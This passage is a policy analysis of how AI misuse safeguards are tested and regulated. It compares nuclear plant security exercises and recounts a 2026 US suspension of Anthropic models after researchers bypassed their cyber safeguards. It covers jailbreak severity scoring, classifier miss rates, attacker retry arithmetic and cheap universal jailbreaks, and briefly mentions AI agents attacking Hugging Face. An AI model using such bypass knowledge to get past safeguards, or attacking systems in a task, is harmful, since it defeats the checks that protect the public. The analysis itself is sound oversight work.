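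An alarm helps guards interrupt an attack only if it sounds early enough. If the guards need six minutes to arrive and the remaining barriers delay the attackers for eight, the guards have time. If the alarm sounds at the last barrier, they may arrive too late even though the sensor worked. Attackers can also choose their route, so the site is only as well protected as its weakest route.

The formula has a rough equivalent for AI. Suppose monitoring identifies 95 per cent of malicious users before they have enough help, but closing their accounts stops only 30 per cent of those identified because the rest come back. Together, the two measures stop about 28 per cent of all malicious users. A developer that reported only the detection rate would make its protection look more than three times as effective as it is. A review of past conversations may also come too late to interrupt a fast cyberattack.

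### Who plays the attacker?

Operators know in advance when an exercise will take place. The NRC says this notice is necessary for safety and to arrange the two groups of guards. The safety reason is a good one, since armed guards could mistake an unannounced exercise for a real attack. But an announced exercise tests prepared guards, so it provides weaker evidence about how they would react to an attack on an ordinary night.

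The mock attackers also have ties to the industry. An NRC background paper states that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, administers one of the two forces and the plant operators Entergy and NextEra administer the other. The NRC counters this conflict of interest by having its inspectors and military advisers oversee the attackers, supplying standard equipment, and writing the scenarios with little input from operators. It does not use these protections when it observes an operator's own exercise.

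In July 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended that the NRC give up more control by letting operators, rather than the agency, lead exercises at operating plants. The agency was already under pressure from a presidential order to reduce unnecessary regulatory burdens.

Since January 2026, each three-year cycle has included one NRC-led exercise and one operator-led exercise that the NRC observes. In February, King proposed that the NRC run two exercises in a single visit instead of one, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision on 2 April to keep the single NRC-led exercise. They also approved a larger role for operators in writing scenarios and a new way to describe outcomes that focuses on learning and correcting weaknesses. After the current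 cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will observe one operator-led exercise instead of running its own.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said operators' knowledge of their plants would make the exercises more realistic, and that removing labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" would encourage both sides to learn. The NRC will still choose the target.

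Critics think the exercises will lose their value. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects to phasing out independent inspections that Congress ordered. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union, compared the planned exercises to professional wrestling, staged by the plant's own managers and staff while the NRC watches. Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* reports his criticism and the NRC's reply that focusing on training rather than on passing or failing greatly reduces concerns about conflicts of interest.

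The reply is only partly convincing. Operators have less reason to influence an exercise they can't fail, but such an exercise gives the public less proof that the guards would win. King's paper acknowledges that people may see the NRC's oversight as less direct and operators as less accountable. It also describes plans for an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many elements of the design basis threat an exercise can include. The NRC would evaluate the method before using it, but the industry would still help decide how hard its own test is.

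The NRC's experience is a strong reason to require exercises. According to its background paper, exercises continue to expose weaknesses that written plans don't reveal, even at sites that have been inspected several times.

Other requirements may also loosen. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June and separate from the April decision on exercises, would remove the minimum of ten armed responders per site and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. Each member of the security shift would have to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of annually. Plants would still have to detect, assess, intercept and neutralise threats. The NRC estimates that the rule would save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated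 by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would leave plants more vulnerable.

### What AI developers could copy

The most useful idea to copy is an adversary that the regulator defines. AI developers already describe adversaries, such as the novice with less than $30,000 in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, but each developer chooses its own. One company could pass a test against a curious student while another failed against a trained chemist, and both could report that they had tested for "misuse". A shared definition would make their results comparable. The regulator would also have to update it as AI gives ordinary people new abilities.

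Scheduled retests are also useful for AI safeguards, but three years is far too long for a product that can change in a day. The nuclear industry's experience with software also suggests caution about long intervals. Of the 61 security findings at US power plants in 2025, 41 concerned cybersecurity. The NRC is nevertheless extending the interval between cybersecurity inspections from two years to three. King argues that one should expect many findings when requirements are new, and that operators now comply better. An AI developer should retest on fixed dates and after every significant change.

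The duty to correct faults is easy to transfer to AI in principle. A nuclear operator must record and fix a weakness, and inspectors can check the work. In OpenAI's pilot, METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. A rule that evaluators must retest a fix before closing their report would fill that gap and require no nuclear expertise.

### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear protection system can run the same software for years, so a long record of successful tests remains relevant. AI developers retrain classifiers and replace models far more often. A classifier that passed 30,000 tests may behave differently after an update. Developers can easily rerun the tests, but the old prompts may not reveal the new version's weaknesses.

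Nuclear engineers can also use physics and operating experience to estimate which faults a reactor will face, then test the software on a representative sample. Attackers, however, choose what they send to an AI system. If one disguised request in a million gets past a classifier, random testing will probably miss it, and the measured failure rate will look very low. But an attacker who finds that request can send it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100 per cent.

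A nuclear plant also has fewer possible attack routes than an AI model. Analysts can study the plant's doors, walls and equipment and list plausible ways to reach each target. They may miss some, as exercises continue to show, but the building limits the possibilities. A user of an AI model can phrase a request in a practically unlimited number of ways, spread it over several conversations or combine it with software tools. Nobody can test every route, so a developer can't confidently identify the weakest one.

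Physical attacks are also hard to repeat. People who attack a power plant risk capture or death, and a failed attempt alerts the authorities. Someone attacking an AI model can try again within seconds, so even a very low miss rate gives limited protection if nothing restricts the number of attempts.

Developers can create some of the missing limits themselves. If a developer closes an account after ten harmful attempts, and the classifier misses one in 10,000, each account has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a harmful request through. Assuming independent attempts, an attacker would need about 700 accounts for an even chance of at least one success. With the nuclear classifier's measured miss rate of 5.2 per cent, two accounts would be enough. Strong identity checks can make a good classifier much more useful, but they can't compensate for one that misses one request in 20.

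## What happened when the US government suspended a model over a safeguard?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models three days after their release, because researchers had found a way past the safeguards on one of them. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Officials published almost none of the evidence for imposing or lifting the order, so most of what outsiders know about the bypass comes from Anthropic.

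Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, as are their 5.1 successors. The public version, Fable 5, had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for vetted partners in defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards |
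| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic turns both models off |
| 26 June | The department lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to do so and no details of the threat. The department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

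The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

### What did the bypass prove?

In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld and Shepardson report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Former White House adviser David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's finding and confirmed that someone could remove the guardrails.

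None of them published a technical evaluation to support these claims. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing institute.

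Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company later reported that three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic named could reproduce that. Anthropic is the only source for these results, and it wanted Fable 5 back on sale.

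Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, because the model had done ordinary defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, their letter said that other models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce the results. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, by a group that runs public red-teaming events, also opposed the order, while accepting that determined attackers can get past guardrails. Its description of the bypass comes from Anthropic's statement, so it adds little evidence about what the bypass could do.

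The exploit code fits Anthropic's account less well than the rest. The company's first statement didn't mention the code. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on the day the controls ended, does mention it, and describes everything in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block. Moussouris describes scripts that test whether a patch works. If she means the same code, readers could disagree about whether it was a routine check or the beginnings of an attack.

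The two sides also judged different things. Anthropic judged the bypass by the model's output, which was unremarkable if its comparisons are right. Officials seem to have been more worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set for a national security threat. The worry was reasonable, because a safeguard that fails on something trivial may later fail on something serious. But Amazon's report was weak evidence for that worry. AISI has got past every safeguard it has reported testing, so officials should have assumed that some bypass existed before Amazon found one, and they needed to know how much of the model's capability this one exposed.

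Freifeld and Shepardson report that the government wanted assurances that the models could not be used to harm the United States. No developer could give such assurances if they were meant literally. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI's record supports the claim.

### The case for acting fast

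Officials had a good reason not to wait for proof. On 12 June they couldn't be sure that the bypass was narrow, and finding out takes longer than a cyberattack, which can follow a successful request within hours. If the bypass had been universal, each day the model stayed open to the public would have given attackers help that couldn't be taken back, while Anthropic could restore a suspended model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

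This argument supports a pause while someone tests the bypass, but it is a poor justification for the actual order. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations using it to defend software. Rozenshtein points out that controls of this kind could bar some of Anthropic's own researchers from the model they needed to fix. The most useful test, checking whether other public models gave the same results, probably needed only a few days, but the controls lasted eighteen.

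### What evidence ended the suspension?

The Commerce Department first restored the model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick said the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, which Lutnick could change at any time. The list was presumably the safeguard that satisfied him, since it was the main thing that separated these users from everyone else.

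A list would not work for Fable 5, because Anthropic wanted to offer the model to the public. The company trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

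Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). He didn't say what standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier or the promises mattered more.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would be the best evidence available, but the institute doesn't appear to have confirmed it publicly and may not be free to. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. CAISI was also in some disorder. In August, Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, complained to Lutnick that it had no permanent leader and that its previous head had been ousted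 after four days.

Even if Anthropic reports CAISI's verdict accurately, it is a strange reason to lift the controls. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, CAISI's tests are as much evidence against the suspension as for the restoration. This is harder to explain given Kessler's testimony that the department assesses such risks at CAISI.

### Why blocking one technique doesn't make a safeguard robust

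The 99 per cent figure measures how often the new classifier stops a technique Anthropic trained it to stop. If the bakery trained its classifier to block one wording that reveals the oven temperature, a customer who tried a different approach might still get the temperature as easily as before.

Even for the known technique, a miss rate of one in 100 would give an attacker a 50% chance of getting through within about 69 independent attempts. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested.

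To measure general robustness, testers would have to attack the old and new versions for the same number of hours, using methods that Anthropic had not trained either version to stop. CAISI may have done something like this, but its results aren't public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is a partial substitute. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but they needed only $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain they tested, and $24 for cyber alone. An attacker who failed against Fable 5 could have turned to models that were cheaper to attack, although officials would say that those models were less dangerous.

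The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so the 99 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

Within three months of the suspension, Anthropic had loosened its cyber safeguards to let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's bypass had achieved. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the newest safeguards block 60 per cent fewer harmless requests, partly because of this change.

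The published evidence for August's looser biology safeguards has a similar gap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. It says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no detection rate. This omission is more serious than the missing cyber figures because, by Anthropic's assessment, Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

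### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute was harder to resolve because governments and developers had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria. They then add the scores to get an initial level, as the trade publication IT Brief explains.

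The table scores two invented jailbreaks. It assumes that every criterion runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| Criterion | Question | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | 0: free scanners find the same flaw | 4: it greatly speeds up experts' work on serious attacks |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | 0: one flaw in one program | 3: most common business software |
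| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | 4: it works first time | 2: it takes some skill and several tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the method? | 4: it is on a public forum | 0: a trusted researcher reported it in confidence |
| Total | | 8 | 9 |

The totals are close, but the framework rates the two jailbreaks very differently. A capability gain of 0 ends the scoring, so jailbreak A is CJS-0 however easy it is to find and use. Jailbreak B is dangerous and would become more so if the method leaked, which would raise its discoverability to 4 and its total to 13. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a fix will take a long time, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed flaws, like those CAISI combined in ChatGPT Agent.

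Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. This is sensible for a single finding, but it also means that a competitor's weak safeguards can make a jailbreak look less severe, just as they can lower an estimate of uplift.

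Anthropic said that Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, which would make it CJS-0. If Sacks's account is right, it would score near the top for capability gain. The framework could not have settled this disagreement, but it would have reduced much of it to claims that testers from outside Anthropic could check.

The framework is still an early draft, and no government or other developer appears to have adopted it. Anthropic already uses the framework's terms in its system cards and has opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Gleave, who criticised the terms of earlier bounties, finds this channel markedly more transparent. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the channel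 doesn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreaks.

### Objections to the procedure

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue the order. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay counters that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. It also notes that the department cited a provision about military intelligence users in particular countries to justify an order covering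 foreign nationals everywhere.

Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but says it is far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also objects to the secrecy. The department often sends private letters to restrict sales to specific customers, but it had never used one so broadly, and other developers couldn't learn from this letter what would get their own models suspended.

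Members of both parties in Congress asked for the missing evidence. On 18 June, four House members wrote to request the red-team reports behind the decision, the results for comparable models and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable flaws from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. They also accepted that the government may have been responding to real security concerns (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

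It was awkward for Anthropic to complain because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that cybersecurity was one of the four risks he named and that Amazon was arguably the third party. But Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and Amazon's report was not a full assessment. As an investor, Amazon could have lost money from the suspension, which makes its warning more credible but doesn't show how serious the flaw was.

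The government was more lenient with OpenAI that month. Gold reports that it asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". GPT-5.6 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5 by the usual measures. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, while nobody had reported one for Fable 5.

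There are reasons to treat the two cases differently. Fable 5 was already available to the public, and officials say Anthropic refused the kind of request that OpenAI accepted. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau can limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary review process in the president's 2 June executive order. If those reasons explain the different treatment, a company's willingness to cooperate mattered more than the measured strength of its safeguards.

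## What must developers show regulators before deployment?

As of December 2026, developers can release a powerful AI model in the European Union, the United States or Britain without a regulator's approval. EU law requires them to test the model and reduce the risks, and those that follow the EU's code of practice also send the regulator a report. California requires developers to publish their assessments. The US government asks for early access to new models, and Britain has no law written specifically for them. None of these rules specifies how well a safeguard must perform.

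### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

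The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code came out. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to persuade the Commission some other way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to requiring a safeguard evaluation. Safeguards must be robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or attempts to remove a model's refusals through further training. If a developer's case for release depends on a safeguard, the evaluation must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether people can get around it, and whether its effectiveness is likely to change.

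Under the Code, the developer decides how much robustness is sufficient. The developer must define levels of risk in advance, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and justify accepting the risk that remains. Two developers that assumed different adversaries could both call their safeguards sufficiently robust, even if one set was far easier to break.

The developer explains its reasoning in a model report and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In limited circumstances, the developer can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, so it may check the report after the public has the model.

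Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. Evaluators are scarce, so some searches will fail even when the terms are reasonable. But a search may also fail because the developer offers too little time or a restrictive contract, so the AI Office would need to look at the terms as well as the search.

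METR has published a sample framework of the commitments a developer might put in writing. It covers model reports and incident reporting, and the November 2025 version has a section on independent external evaluators. Developers without a large policy team could save a lot of work by adapting it. But a framework only describes what a company intends to do, so a regulator also needs the test results.

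The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is a short time to investigate a company and reach a decision, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There has therefore been little opportunity to learn how much robustness the Commission will demand.

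### The American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

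California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the developer's own safety framework. This makes safety promises enforceable, but a company can limit its liability by promising less. Each fine is also at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes duties similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state reviews a model's safeguards before release.

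Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, and at that pace a yearly audit could easily come after two launches.

Two other California bills deal with who checks AI models. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors with standards of conduct. Neither would make certification a condition of release. A register could help developers find competent auditors and make it easier to report bad ones, but it wouldn't solve the shortage of qualified auditors.

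### The federal government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models. National security agencies use classified benchmarks to decide which models the review covers, according to *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the government can extend that access to "trusted partners" to help secure critical infrastructure. The order does not create a licence, a mandatory safety test or a government veto.

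Officials had until August to produce the framework for these reviews. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers test safeguards as well as capabilities. Thirty days would at least be enough for a serious attempt to break the safeguards.

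On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Breaking the accord would not be illegal, though it would embarrass the company and the president.

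Voluntary measures can still become hard to refuse. WilmerHale expects that parts of the June order may appear in procurement standards and contracts, which would bind companies that sell to the government. The Commerce Department's warning to companies after the Fable 5 directive gives developers another reason to take part.

### Britain, and the technical guidance

Britain has one of the most experienced groups of safeguard testers, but no statute gives them access to models. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in the country's approach, including a lack of safety evidence before release and of power to halt deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act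 if it disagrees with the company. When AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, no British law entitled it to check again.

In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider legislation to force testing before deployment if needed. ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* quotes him as calling Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. He has a point, because a badly written law could turn a cooperative relationship into a legalistic one. But good access today does not answer the committee's objection, which is about what happens when cooperation fails.

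Government guidance explains some of what the laws leave vague. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidelines, AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. The second draft, from January 2025, advises developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk and make sure they have managed it before deployment. On 12 October 2026, AISI published its views on technical best practice, including which practices developers need most urgently and how it will work with industry to develop them. If the most urgent practices still need developing, a regulator would struggle to write a detailed test into law today.

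| Rule or guidance | Evidence about safeguards | Who checks | Before release? | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adversarial testing, and steps to assess and reduce risks | European Commission | The developer must test, but needs no approval | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model report, including robustness to attack | AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | Report due by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | The developer loses a simple way to show that it complies with the Act |
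| US executive order of 2 June (voluntary) | Access to the model; details of the tests are secret | National security agencies | Yes, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No penalty in the order |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Safety assessments | Internal and external auditors | No government approval | No legal penalty |
| California SB 53 | Published framework and summary of risk assessment | State, after publication | Summary due by release, but no approval | Up to $1 million per violation |
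| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework and risk assessment | State, after publication | No approval | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Outside auditor | Audit follows a yearly schedule | Enforcement by the state |
| United Kingdom | None required by a frontier AI law | AISI, by agreement | Often, if the developer agrees | None under a frontier AI law |
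| NIST AI 800-1 (guidance) | Measured misuse risk and the steps taken to manage it | The developer | Recommended | None |

### Is there a pass mark, or a nuclear test?

None of the published rules sets a numerical pass mark for a safeguard. Their numbers are thresholds for which companies the rules cover, how large a fine can be or how much harm counts as a catastrophe. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an event can be. The classified American benchmarks may include numbers, but their known purpose is to identify and assess powerful models, not to approve safeguards.

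A regulator setting a pass mark could limit either the risk or the attacker's chance of success. A limit on risk, such as less than one catastrophe in 10,000 years, would be closer to what the public cares about. But a developer would need an uplift model to show that it met this limit, and uplift models rely heavily on expert guesses. A limit on the attacker's chance of success, like the one in the bakery's specification, would be easier to check. The regulator would still have to decide which testers to use and how many hours to give them, but every developer would face the same standard.

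Several of these rules cover nuclear misuse, but only as part of the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU Code requires signatories to consider that category, and California and New York include it in their definitions of catastrophic risk. None of these rules prescribes a nuclear test or requires someone with nuclear clearance to grade a model's answers. The June executive order concentrates on cybersecurity, and the second draft of AI 800-1 has specific guidance for cyber, chemical and biological misuse but not for nuclear misuse. A developer could comply with every rule in the table without showing its nuclear safeguards to a weapons specialist.

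### Should the national laboratories do the testing?

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the federal government to lead the testing of frontier models. At a hearing soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, she argued that the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security should take part. The committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports her exchange with Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University. He noted that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts, and said that people don't accept paperwork as the response to safety concerns this large in any other field.

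Cantwell published a fuller plan on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet the standards before release. The audits would make outside evidence a condition of deployment, which no rule in the table does. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and loss of control among the risks the standards would address. It does not mention nuclear weapons, although at the hearing Cantwell had called for nuclear experts.

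The ATOMIC Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, is the most specific nuclear proposal. National laboratories would test whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information or let users bypass their safeguards, and would help develop fixes. The programme would run for seven years, with annual reports to Congress (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). It would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News (2026) takes these to include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

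KSL NewsRadio reports that the tests would take place before public deployment. The sponsors' summary mentions standards, recommendations to Congress and access for testers, but no power to stop a release. Under the bill as summarized, a developer could still release a model after a laboratory found that it reveals weapons information. The bill would nevertheless be an important change, because nuclear tests would no longer depend on voluntary partnerships such as Anthropic's with the NNSA.

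An earlier Senate bill would set stronger penalties for developers who don't take part in testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, they could not deploy a model without complying, and violators would face steep daily fines. But developers would comply by taking part in the programme, so this bill, too, would not require models to pass the tests.

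The laboratories would also need funding for these tests. AGORA's *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the National Nuclear Security Administration* reproduces a law that limits the NNSA's AI funding from 2026 onwards to its nuclear security missions and requires outside programmes to pay the full cost of its help. Tests of nuclear safeguards should fit within those missions. Broader tests of cyber or biological safeguards probably would not, so a law that put the laboratories in charge of all this testing would have to fund it separately.

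### Licensed auditors and the power to stop a release

Other bills rely on private auditors. The leading one in the House began in June 2026 as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Large developers would hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Before releasing a model, developers would disclose which risks they had assessed and what they had done about them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

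*The Great American AI Act*, a 2026 draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defines an audit as checking both whether a developer complies and whether its framework and risk reduction are adequate to achieve "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation. An auditor could therefore fail a developer that kept all its promises if the promises were too weak. But the definition gives no number for "acceptable", so two auditors could reasonably disagree.

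The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also require a congressional watchdog to report each year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The suspension power would give officials a clearer legal basis than they had for the Fable 5 directive. But a biological or nuclear project may take months, so officials would find it harder to show that its risk is "imminent" than they would for a fast cyberattack.

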